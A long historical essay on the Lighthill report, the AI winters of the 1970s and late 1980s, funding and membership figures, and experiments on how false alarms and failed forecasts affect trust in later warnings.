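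The split Lighthill predicted, which he called "fission", partly happened. By the 1990s, researchers in vision, speech, language and robotics had their own conferences and largely their own methods. Lighthill had expected the split because he thought success would keep depending on specialised knowledge of each application, and it did for about the period his forecast covered. Large neural networks have since brought these subjects back together, and a single model can now handle text, pictures and speech.

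The last forecast in the table was partly self-fulfilling. Lighthill predicted that category B would eventually lose funding because it was failing, and he said so to the body that funded most of this research in Britain. The later loss of funding is therefore hardly independent evidence that he was right.

Lighthill was more open-minded about neural networks than the leaders of AI were. He put them in category C, and noted the "potential value" of studying networks that could recall associations, classify things and generalise from examples. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his part in developing modern neural networks, was a student in the Edinburgh group doing this kind of work. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) lists his 1977 thesis on computer vision among the group's work. But Lighthill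 valued such networks as theories of the brain, and showed no sign of expecting them to produce the general-purpose machine he thought so remote.

### Impossible, or only far off?

Lighthill wrote mostly about how soon a general-purpose program might arrive. He concluded that it "seems as remote as ever", and students of the subject thought it unrealistic to expect one in the 20th century. He declined to discuss later prospects because speculation about them was "too uncertain to justify mentioning" or to guide any decision on research. He would have had no reason to stop at 2000 if he believed he had shown such machines to be impossible.

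Some of Lighthill's reasoning, however, did not depend on missed deadlines. The combinatorial explosion would be as serious in 2050 as in 1972 for a program that searched in the same way. He also warned that it might prove impossible to simulate the brain's powers of self-organisation "through ingenious software developments", because neurobiologists had found evidence that the brain relies on specialised hardware.

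In the survey, Lighthill strongly claims that existing methods would not produce general intelligence for decades, and hints that software might never do so. Television viewers in 1973 heard a stronger version of this claim, while Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) gives a milder one, in which Lighthill thought real benefits were at least 25 years away.

### Four replies

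Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wrote the longest reply. He wanted the B to stand for "basic" research, aimed at finding out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. He thought most of the important ideas in AI had come from this research. He also thought robots were useful because they stopped researchers from unknowingly doing part of the work themselves. For example, nobody had realised how messy real images were until somebody connected a camera to a computer.

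Sutherland called the failure of the "wilder forecasts" irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had achieved. He wrote that it would be remarkable if a handful of scientists had matched in twenty-five years what evolution had taken a million years to do. He was right about merit, but the council also had to judge what its funding would achieve, and past forecasts were relevant to that. His answer on the combinatorial explosion was better. He said researchers had known about it for years and were looking for ways round it, and "one simply cannot know at this stage" how far they would get.

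Sutherland wrote that Britain had little first-class basic research and that much of the country's work was seven years behind the Americans. He thought it would be a waste to spend £1 million at once, and recommended sending young researchers to the United States and buying an American computer, the PDP-10.

Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, broadly agreed with Lighthill. He denied that by-products justified category B, since many of the programming techniques that AI researchers claimed were older or had come from elsewhere. He had first heard one of Sutherland's "recent" insights sixteen years earlier, from people working on language. But he thought it would be equally disastrous to decide that AI was bad and cut it off or to give it privileged access to money. He argued that the label "AI" covered too many different activities for a single policy, and that "the sooner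 we forget it the better".

Christopher Longuet-Higgins had helped Michie found the Edinburgh department, but he also agreed with Lighthill on most points. He thought AI was valuable mainly for what it could reveal about human thought, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for that work. His one real objection was that Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware and too little to its software. He predicted that programs expressing theories of human abilities would be more valuable than mathematical models of the brain for some time to come.

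Michie complained that Lighthill, whose list of some fifty names included McCarthy, Minsky and other leading Americans, had only read their work and never asked for their opinions. He also suggested that Lighthill should have asked to see the Edinburgh robot when he visited. Michie compared building robots to building wind tunnels, which nobody would call the bridge between aircraft design and the study of birds. The real bridge is aerodynamics, he argued, and AI was trying to develop the equivalent theory of intelligence. The council had other advice besides Lighthill's, since another of its panels, made up of computer professionals, had recently recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence.

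None of the four argued that general machine intelligence was impossible, and none predicted when it would be achieved. They disagreed about whether AI was a science in its own right.

### A mirage on television

In June 1973 the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution in London in which Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. It was part of a series called *Controversy*, which, according to Cole (2017), was unusual in showing scientists disagreeing face to face and taking questions from the audience.

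The programme's title was much blunter than the survey. The listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, described him as "very pessimistic about the possibility" of using computers, "even the very largest", to give robots anything like human intelligence. It opened with the ambitious predictions of twenty years before, followed by the question of whether the dreams were fading. The word "mirage" and the reference to the largest computers suggest that more time and better machines would not help. So the broadcaster connected the old forecasts with doubt about whether such robots were possible, but it is harder to tell what viewers concluded.

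In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (McCarthy, 1973), McCarthy planned to answer the argument from disappointment by saying that making machines as intelligent as people "may take a long time" and asking why anyone should call the field a failure after 25 years. He also planned to argue that abandoning AI would amount to deciding that understanding how intelligence works was impossible or not worthwhile. That argument goes too far, since a council short of money can stop funding research it considers possible and worthwhile. After watching the tapes of the programme, McCarthy (1974) wrote that the editing was fair and the result representative.

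### McCarthy's explanation of the missed dates

McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, published in the journal Artificial Intelligence in 1974, is the best analysis of the missed dates by anyone involved. Much of it defends the field. Lighthill had used the automatic landing system as an example. McCarthy replied that this system relied on radio signals and a clear, straight runway, and that a machine would need AI if it had to find a dirt strip by sight and avoid the cows and potholes. He also said that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, though some had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general rules for avoiding it.

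He then asked whether the field had deserved the attack, and partly agreed that it had. Every so often, he wrote, somebody invents a general scheme that is supposed to handle any problem once the machine has the relevant knowledge. His examples were PLANNER, a programming language from MIT, and Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver. Belief in each had led to published predictions that computers would reach certain levels of performance by certain times. The goals might have been met if the inventors had been right about their schemes, but "regrettably they were mistaken".

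On this account, the dates were based on the methods, as the geologist's drilling date was based on the map, so the missed dates were mainly evidence against the methods. McCarthy still expected one such general scheme to work eventually.

He asked inventors to express their hopes "in a more guarded form", which he said would be "a great relief" to everyone else in AI. So at least one leading researcher believed that a few people's forecasts were hurting their colleagues. He himself still had a bet that computers would beat a chess master by 1978, but said he would not be extremely surprised to lose. He did not see how anyone could set a date after which failure to solve master-level chess would make AI as a whole a disappointment.

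### Why the council asked

The usual story depends on missed predictions having caused the review, and they probably were one cause. Bushell writes that by the early 1970s the council was worried that British AI was not delivering the results its researchers had promised. But the archives contain several other explanations for the review.

The council may have distrusted particular people. Brian Flowers, who chaired the council when it gave Lighthill guidance, was in touch with him by September 1971. A letter from Flowers to Lighthill mentions "plausible charlatans", much as ALPAC's draft had mentioned "charlatans and crooks". Extravagant forecasts can make a funder suspect researchers of boasting, but so can self-promotion, and suspicion from either cause doesn't show that the council thought intelligent machines were impossible.

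Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, gives another reason for the report. He describes the council's invitation to Lighthill as a reaction to discord among the senior staff there. Howe took over Gregory's research group and later ran the AI department, so he knew the people well. Michie wanted to find the principles for building intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted to use computers to understand the mind. They also fell out over administrative duties and access to computers. Gregory left in 1970, and the university broke the department up into a "school" of separate units, but the tension continued. Lighthill's categories closely matched these divisions. He approved of the kind of work that Longuet-Higgins did and disapproved of Michie's.

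Agar's main explanation is Lighthill's character. Throughout his career, Lighthill believed that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. He had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory. According to an obituary that Agar cites, he held back his most famous paper, on jet noise, for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. Someone with these views would probably have disliked category B even if its researchers had never named a date.

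This does not fully explain the review, because Michie was keen on industrial uses. In 1969 he and Howe had set up a company to sell POP-2, the programming language his department had developed. Agar wonders whether Lighthill knew about this commercial work or chose to ignore it. If Lighthill already disliked general research, as Agar's explanation holds, a list of broken promises would have been very useful to him. The missed dates therefore look more like support for the review's argument than the reason for the review.

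### What changed in Britain

Bushell reports that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after 1973. Howe writes that Lighthill's survey caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among the academic establishment, which lasted a decade. The online introduction to the *Lighthill Report* uses almost the same sentence, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

Edinburgh suffered most. In 1974, after an internal review, the university replaced its school with a single Department of Artificial Intelligence and put Michie in a separate research unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. By 1979, according to Williams and colleagues, the department had only four academic staff. The damage was slightly less than that figure suggests, because two of the department's best-known researchers, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, moved to the university's computer science department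 that year and continued their work there.

Research did not stop, even in robotics. The Edinburgh robot Freddy II, which could pick parts out of a heap and assemble a wooden toy, ran from 1973 to 1976. David Warren and colleagues wrote a fast version of the programming language Prolog for the DECsystem-10, the American machine that Sutherland and Michie had both asked for.

Lighthill's survey also affected what researchers said about the dangers of AI. According to Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, Michie proposed a meeting in 1971 about threats, including unemployment and military dangers, under the title "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher". When he gathered ten people at Lake Como in Italy in June 1972 to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence, "responsibility" had become "implications", and the agenda covered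 benefits as well.

The group still listed serious risks, such as losing control of systems too complex to understand, but its joint conclusion called for no action until the technology had developed further. Michie knew by then that Lighthill's survey threatened his funding, and Powell suggests this influenced the change. The timing is consistent with this, though the conference's sponsor or the other guests could also have preferred a broader agenda. If Powell is right, the pressure on AI research made one of its leaders less willing to dwell on risks, even though he still expected the machines to arrive.

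### The Alvey programme

Official interest returned in the early 1980s. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, and British researchers and officials wanted to respond. *Proposals for R&D in Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems (IKBS)* (Sparck Jones, 1984) dates the research council's first proposals to May 1982 and a government committee's larger proposals, made under the chairmanship of John Alvey, to that September. The Alvey programme started in 1983 and paid for joint projects between companies and universities.

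In October 1982, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI research. Agar quotes their verdict that Lighthill's report "was right for its day". They also wanted to strengthen Edinburgh, with a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities". They were not neutral judges of the report, since Needham had agreed with it in print in 1973 and both men were on Lighthill's list of people whose views or writings he had used. But their review shows that people could endorse the cuts of the 1970s and still want to spend money on AI in the 1980s, because for these two, at least, the earlier judgment had been about timing and quality.

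In November 1982 Lighthill told the council's chairman, John Kingman, that his survey had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", partly because it had allowed the university to move Michie "to the sidelines".

The founders of the Alvey programme still avoided the name "artificial intelligence" and called their subject "intelligent knowledge-based systems", or IKBS, which covered vision, speech and language as well as expert systems. Policy@Manchester attributes the label to a group of leading AI academics who did not want Lighthill's criticisms to taint the new programme. *Lighthill 17 years on*, a 1990 article, argues that his ideas were still a severe handicap under Alvey, because officials would support work on machines or on brains but not the general research in between. If so, his objection to this research, which he called category B, still affected funding after general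 confidence in AI had recovered.

After years of low funding, Britain had very few AI scientists when the Japanese project began, and probably only one university department capable of the work, according to *Contemporary Cybernetics*, which summarises an official evaluation by the consultant Erik Arnold. Arnold judged the programme a big success in reviving the subject. At Edinburgh, the academic staff grew from 4 to 15.

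Howe writes that confidence returned because expert systems were solving practical problems. Nobody had built a general-purpose intelligence or answered Lighthill's argument about the combinatorial explosion. Edinburgh's work when money was short also helped indirectly, because its version of Prolog strongly influenced the Japanese project, which frightened the British government into funding AI again.

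In 1986 Lighthill told an interviewer that "the development of AI has been very much as I forecast". He had a good case then, since expert systems relied on detailed human knowledge of narrow subjects and no one was close to building a general-purpose machine.

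## Funding and membership figures from the 1970s and 1980s

Basic AI research in Britain shrank after 1973, but most AI money was American, and the American figures for the 1970s look very little like a collapse. Membership in the field's societies and attendance at its conferences both rose. Both should have fallen if missed deadlines had persuaded people that AI was hopeless.

### Members, conferences and courses

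In Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's survey came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew by roughly 19% a year before the survey and by a little over 20% a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so the general expansion of computing explains only part of the rise.

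About ten people started the field at Dartmouth in 1956, and nearly 1,000 registered for its international conference in 1977. In 1979, American researchers founded an independent AI association. They had outgrown their existing group, which needed the ACM's approval for its budgets and conferences. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s, according to Google's counts of words in English-language texts. Its growth had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period that histories usually describe as a golden age.

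In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports a similar trend in teaching. The ACM's 1968 model curriculum recommended its one AI course only to master's students and to undergraduates specialising in theory. The 1978 version recommended an AI elective and added Lisp, the programming language AI researchers favoured, to a core course. By 1988 a curriculum task force counted AI and robotics among the nine core areas of computer science.

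These figures are good evidence that interest in AI did not collapse, but weaker evidence of what people believed. A chemist could join SIGART to learn about programs like DENDRAL without expecting a machine ever to match a person. Google's counts include books critical of AI, several of which appeared in these years. Still, membership nearly tripled in five years, which is hard to explain if computer scientists had generally concluded that the field's goal was impossible.

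Researchers' hopes for a quick breakthrough did fade, partly for a mathematical reason. In the 1970s, theorists worked out how the effort of solving a problem grows with its size. Many of the problems AI researchers had chosen, such as those in planning and game playing, turned out to be "NP-complete" or worse, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem gets larger. This strengthened Lighthill's argument about the combinatorial explosion, and would have done so even if Simon had never set dates for his predictions.

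### What the big laboratories lost

SIGART could gain members while the richest laboratories lost funding, because a membership count includes everyone equally and DARPA's AI budget depended on a few officials. Haigh accepts that this may have happened. AI-generated notes on an interview with him, in TWiT's *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, describe a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

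Even there, the conditions of funding seem to have changed more than the amounts. Lawrence Roberts, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1969, gave AI its own line in the budget. Officials then had to defend that line to the Defense Department and Congress, and they asked the laboratories for interim reports and more tangible results. According to the National Research Council, funding for the three universities "did not cease or even diminish much". But the council's history relies mainly on published accounts and interviews, with little from the funding agencies' own records.

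There seems to be no published series of yearly AI spending by DARPA or the National Science Foundation for the 1970s. In *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* (1985), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that in the early 1980s DARPA spent $15–20 million a year on AI and the foundation $5–6 million. Three smaller government funders brought the estimated annual total to $27–35 million.

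Without a figure for 1970, nobody can tell whether that was a fall. *NLP Meets the World* reports that Hendler believed American funding did fall in the 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with the National Research Council's account. Hendler and the Council may be describing different laboratories. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), for instance, lost the DARPA money for its robot work.

### The Mansfield Amendment

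American laboratories also faced a change in the law that was unrelated to their forecasts, the Mansfield Amendment. The National Research Council records that it was part of Public Law 91-121, passed on 19 November 1969. Haigh incorrectly dates it to 1973, the same year as Lighthill's survey. KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check* identifies the amendment as section 203 and dates ARPA's renaming as DARPA to 1972, so Haigh probably treated several events as one.

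The amendment required military research to have a "direct and apparent" use in a specific military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but the pressure for practical results remained. Some military support for basic research fell quickly, and several of the Defense Department's basic computer science programmes moved to the National Science Foundation. Roberts and his successors had to justify AI by its immediate usefulness to the armed forces, which would have been difficult even for a chess program that had won the world title in 1967, as Simon had predicted.

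The law explains the general push towards applied work better than missed dates do, since it came four years before Lighthill's survey and covered every science the military paid for. But it doesn't explain everything, because Lighthill's survey also led the Defense Department to set up a panel on DARPA's AI programme. The panel, which included leading AI researchers, raised some of the same doubts, and George Heilmeier, who soon became DARPA's director, drew on its findings. The National Research Council, following a 1982 study by James Fleck, credits the survey and the panel with moving DARPA money out of robotics, which hurt SRI badly.

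If Fleck was right, disappointment with AI's record cost some American researchers funding. The AI researcher Saul Amarel disagreed, saying of Lighthill's survey that "it didn't affect this country". Either way, DARPA continued to fund AI while choosing between kinds of AI research.

### A test case in speech

DARPA's speech programme should be a good test of the usual story, because it had a written target, a deadline and a sponsor that stopped funding it. But Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, was a prominent disbeliever from the start. In 1969, two years before the programme began, he published a letter attacking the "untrustworthy engineers" who thought flexible recognition of continuous speech was possible. He then led a National Academy of Sciences committee that advised Roberts against the programme. Roberts recalled him saying that it would be impossible to make a computer understand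 human speech. Pierce was wrong about what machines could do, but the programme's results can't have been the reason for his disbelief.

Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell, recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts accepted a five-year programme at $3 million a year and intended to follow it with another five years. Allowing for inflation, $3 million a year was roughly a third of DARPA's regular AI budget in the early 1980s, so losing it would matter a great deal to the groups involved.

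Five large groups took part. In 1976 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, HARPY and HEARSAY, and the contractor Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated a third. Nobody tested the system that SRI built with the System Development Corporation. Because of the dispute over HARPY's test results, some DARPA managers considered the programme a failure, and DARPA never funded the second five years.

People close to the decision explained it differently. J. C. R. Licklider, who had run DARPA's computing office twice, thought the programme had met its main objectives but hadn't produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". He also recalled that many people felt the work was "a bit ahead of its time". At the 1984 conference panel, which McDermott and colleagues transcribed, Ronald Ohlander of DARPA said his own colleagues had told him that the agency cut speech research to pay for new work.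 He added that most of DARPA's AI programme stayed intact.

None of this fits the usual story well. According to Licklider, the researchers met the target and lost the money anyway, and "ahead of its time" is a judgment about timing. The views of the managers who thought the programme had failed fit it better, but there is no sign that they thought the task was impossible. DARPA returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984, this time agreeing the tests with the researchers beforehand and running them every year.

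The choice of target also mattered, because a system could understand 1,000 words in a quiet room, as promised, and still be useless to an admiral. Mark Stefik, an AI researcher, took the episode as a warning against imposing short-term milestones on an undeveloped field.

IBM continued its own speech research. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, but a mainframe took all night to process one sentence, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in *Communications of the ACM*.

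### Expert systems and the new money

The boom of the 1980s began with a more modest promise than Simon's. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a former student of Simon's, argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, wrote down what they knew as rules and ran the rules on test cases. When the program got a case wrong, the engineer traced the rules behind the mistake and asked the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum led much of this work. His group built MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, and then removed the medical rules, leaving a general reasoning program, or "shell", to which other people could add rules about their own subjects.

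The best advertisement for expert systems was XCON, which John McDermott designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It initially used 480 rules to work out which components a customer's order for a VAX computer required. According to Haigh, DEC reported that XCON and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year. A company could buy such a system without an opinion on whether machines would ever think.

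Most of the software was in Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers, so several firms, including two that came out of MIT, sold expensive workstations with processors designed for it. The Office of Technology Assessment reported an estimated market of $50 million for these Lisp machines, and industry spending of $66–75 million on AI products in 1983. Many experts thought the spending figure was based on too broad a definition of AI.

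Governments joined in because they feared falling behind. Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that could reason logically and converse in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned for an American response, warning that Japan would otherwise overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems.

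DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Program, planning to spend $600 million on it in the first five years. The program aimed to build a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. DARPA persuaded Congress to fund it on the assumption that existing methods needed only better hardware to be used on a large scale. Newell and Simon had made much the same assumption in 1958, and missing the new targets would again be evidence mainly against the methods.

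The National Research Council reproduces yearly figures for federal spending on AI research in this period. The figures shown here are in millions of dollars and include Strategic Computing.

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| Applied research | 61.5 | 94.0 | 170.5 | 171.5 | 188.0 |
| Total | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252.0 | 257.0 | 274.0 |
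| DARPA's part of the total | 77.6 | 112.1 | 179.0 | 179.5 | 187.0 |

Total federal spending on AI more than doubled in two years, then grew by about 9% over the next two, barely more than inflation. DARPA's budget for basic AI research fell from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988. But total federal spending was still at its highest in the last year of the series, after the Lisp machine market had collapsed, so any large fall in government funding came after that collapse.

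### The warning of 1984

Many accounts say that Schank and Minsky warned of the coming collapse in 1984. *AI Winter* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, credits both with the term, and an archived web article, *AI winter*, says they gave the warning at that year's American AI conference. The transcript that Drew McDermott and colleagues published only partly supports this, since Schank was on the panel but Minsky wasn't. Minsky's name comes up once, when the journalist Mitchell Waldrop mentions a seminar they had both attended that week. McDermott, who described the "AI Winter", attributed the phrase only to "some". Minsky may have given a similar warning elsewhere.

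The web article also calls Schank and Minsky survivors of a winter in the 1970s. The panel's speakers used the word only for a possible future event, although one questioner recalled a "severe retrenchment" in speech research after 1975. In the interview that TWiT summarises, Haigh attributes the idea of an earlier winter largely to MIT insiders writing in the 1990s.

Schank warned that disappointed companies would turn against AI. He had noticed large companies staffing new AI groups with people who had done little more than read a book on the subject. But he also worried that expectations were too low, meaning that researchers were giving up the hard scientific questions for product development, which was easier and better paid. He told them, "We are nowhere near the solution."

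B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State thought that people had too much faith in simple designs and that they expected to get much further by running 30,000 rules instead of a few hundred, another example of Bar-Hillel's fallacy of the successful first step. Chandrasekaran predicted an "AI dusk" in which the bubble would shrink without bursting. Ohlander expected some companies to fail but government funding to continue and probably grow, and he was right for the next four years. But he was wrong to put the chance of another cut like the one in speech research at "nil".

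A year later, the Office of Technology Assessment described the danger more exactly, asking whether expensive failures would lead to "a casting of doubt on the entire AI enterprise" when the real problem was that existing concepts were immature and limited. In other words, it feared that people would treat the failure of a method as evidence about the whole field.

### How the boom ended

Lisp machines lost their market first, in 1987, when engineers could buy cheaper general-purpose workstations that did the job. Expert systems lasted longer but disappointed many buyers. A small change in practice could make a system's rules obsolete, and companies that had hoped to spend less on experts had to hire new ones to maintain the software. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few companies could afford that, especially as a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up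 wages.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Relational databases also began as a bold idea that many people thought impractical, and university-connected start-ups sold them in much the same way. They worked well enough to become standard in large companies, and Oracle grew rich selling them. Haigh also points out that computer graphics and scientific computing had their own overoptimistic forecasts, which the technology eventually surpassed. So exaggerated promises don't reliably lead to an AI winter. Customers and sponsors seem to forgive delays when a product is useful in the meantime.

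Strategic Computing is the American case that best fits the usual story. DARPA had set public targets with deadlines, and its contractors struggled to meet them. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up the flagship project to build a self-driving vehicle, although the speech work was going well. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whom Haigh quotes, concluded that DARPA's leaders chose "to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and moved on to high-performance computing for problems such as weather modelling. Federal budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed.

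The Fifth Generation project is a weaker example. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* says Japan stopped funding it because it had not met its goals. The project did fall well short of them, after the government had spent about $400 million. But it was a ten-year plan that ran from 1982 to 1992, so the funding ended on schedule.

This time there was a real AI winter. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Haigh. Grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for doctoral students and young researchers. By 2010, English-language texts mentioned "artificial intelligence" less than a third as often as they had at the peak. AI researchers received four of the first ten Turing Awards, computing's highest honour, but none between 1995 and 2010.

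The contrast strengthens Haigh's argument about the 1970s. Conference attendance and word counts fell during this winter, so they evidently can reflect one, yet they rose in the 1970s.

The figures probably exaggerate the depth of the decline, though, because so many people renamed their work. Even in 1984, at the height of the boom, a man from a large company told a panel that his group was trying to drop the term "AI" and was replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems". In the 1990s programmers sold the same basic technique as "business logic". A 1997 estimate put the number of stand-alone expert systems in use at more than 12,000, with annual sales of about $250 million in North America. American patents in AI, expert systems and neural networks rose from fewer than 20 in 1988 to more than 120 in 1996, helped by looser rules on patenting software. In South Korea, AI funding and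 publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### What people stopped believing

The bust clearly discredited expert systems as a business, but it is harder to establish whether it also made people doubt that machines could ever be intelligent. The best evidence that it did is a remark by Rodney Brooks, a robot builder who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997. "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more," he wrote, and he complained of a retreat into specialised problems. If he was right, researchers had at least stopped talking openly about general machine intelligence. They might have stopped because they thought it impossible, or only because they thought mentioning it would hurt a grant application. Either reaction would count as discredit if it went further than the evidence justified.

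People who had expected intelligence to come from hand-written rules had reason to lose some confidence, because DARPA and many companies had given those rules a large and fairly serious trial. People who favoured other methods had much less reason to change their views, and many carried on. Haigh found that AI became more varied during the winter, as loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for others. Brooks built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings without first building a detailed model of them. Judea Pearl, of the University of California, replaced statements that were simply true or false with networks of probabilities. By about 1992, statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules as the usual way of analysing sentences.

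These approaches began before the winter, which then helped them spread. IBM was doing statistical speech research in the 1970s, Pearl was working on his networks by the mid-1980s, and the paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams that revived neural networks came out in 1986, the year conference attendance peaked. Afterwards, other researchers became more willing to listen. In 1983 a leading textbook had dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences, but by 1995 the new standard textbook gave neural networks a chapter.

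Neural networks had already been through a period of disbelief. Rosenblatt's perceptron was one of the most prominent projects of the late 1950s. Minsky and Papert proved in a 1969 book that a network with a single layer of adjustable connections could recognise only a limited range of patterns, and most computer scientists then lost interest in networks of every kind. Adding more layers removes the limitation, but nobody at the time had a well-known way to train them. Those who lost interest were reacting to a mathematical proof rather than a missed deadline, but they applied a sound result about one design too broadly, to a whole approach that later succeeded.

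Neural networks gained more room but not much more money. They stayed on the margins until the 2010s despite their success at reading cheques, and researchers often described their work as machine learning or pattern recognition because "AI" still meant hand-written rules. Much of the revival happened outside the laboratories that DARPA had built up. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto in the 1980s, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on Reagan's missile defence plan.

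## Experiments and field studies on false alarms and failed forecasts

Membership and budget figures show what people did after early AI deadlines passed, but not why. Psychologists and economists can get closer to the reasons by giving people a forecast that fails and watching how they treat the next one. Much of this research looks for the cry-wolf effect, in which people trust warnings less, or respond to them less, after false alarms. Most of it concerns weather, because forecasters issue weather warnings often enough for researchers to count the failures.

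### Fear of blame and actual blame

A forecaster who expects blame for a false alarm may decide not to give a warning. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Crying wolf*, in ten studies with 5,342 people. In the first, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a very dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, money that would be wasted if the virus never appeared. Some would have to warn under their own names, and others could do it anonymously. On a seven-point scale, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. The groups differed more in their worry about blame, which averaged 4.12 in the named group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

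In another study, of 539 people, some participants imagined a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and the rest imagined one with a 99% chance of killing a million, so the expected number of deaths was almost the same. The researchers asked participants how willing they would be to give up a quarter of a month's income to issue an anonymous warning. Those who imagined the unlikely storm were more willing to pay (3.67 against 3.24) and more afraid of blame (4.39 against 3.65).

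Local policymakers and AI researchers gave similar answers. The researchers asked 498 elected local policymakers in the United States to imagine warning the public about a loss of revenue in a newspaper article. Those facing a 1% chance of losing $100 million were more inclined to stay anonymous than those facing a 99% chance of losing $1 million. But the averages were 3.87 and 4.14 on a five-point scale whose upper end evidently meant signing the article, so both groups leaned towards using their names. In another study, 500 AI researchers worried more about being criticised for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than for warning of a likely, moderate one, although they were told that both were equally important to prepare for.

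All of these results measure fear of blame, because participants were imagining a warning they had not yet given. In a smaller part of the work, Caviola and colleagues studied actual blame by asking participants to judge someone else's decision to warn. Participants thought the decision less justified if the harm never came, even though the warner had the same information in both cases. This effect, called outcome bias, appeared even in a sample of judges and lawyers. Warners who had said the risk was unlikely but worth addressing kept more trust and were blamed less.

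So the fear has some basis, but there is much more evidence for the fear than for the blame, and both kinds of evidence come from invented cases. These cases also differ from the early AI forecasts. A 5% risk that never materialises is not a failed forecast, and blaming the warner for it is a mistake. Simon and Newell said that a computer *would* be chess champion within ten years, so critics who held that against them had a much better case.

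Fear of blame could still be one more reason why the early forecasts that survive come disproportionately from the confident.

### False alarms about icy roads

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes what the researchers believed was the first controlled experiment to find a cry-wolf effect in decisions about weather. Students at the University of Washington played the manager of a company that salts a town's roads. On each of 60 simulated nights, they saw a temperature forecast and chose between spending $1,000 on salt and risking a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. At those prices, salting pays whenever the chance of a freeze is at least 20%.

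Most of the students also had a computer that advised them whether to salt. For some, it recommended salting whenever the chance of a freeze was 10% or more. For others, the threshold was 20%, 30% or 40%. Lower thresholds produce more false alarms but miss fewer freezes. Some students saw only the advice, while others also saw the probability of a freeze.

LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the full results for 354 students. Trust is scored from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("completely"). A compliance score of 1.00 means that students made the recommended choice no more often than students who saw no advice. The counts of missed freezes follow from the other figures by subtraction.

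| Advice to salt from | False alarms | Freezes missed, of 18 | Trust: advice only | Trust: with probability | Compliance: advice only | Compliance: with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, from 2.33 to 2.76 when the two kinds of forecast are averaged. The change was small, but the false-alarm rates were also fairly close together. Compliance rose at first and then fell back, probably because the adviser with the highest warning threshold missed 11 of the 18 freezes. Yet students said they trusted that adviser most. Following its advice exactly would have cost an expected $1,138 a night, compared with $920 for the adviser with the 20% threshold. What people say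 about a forecaster is evidently a poor guide to whether they act on its forecasts or whether they should.

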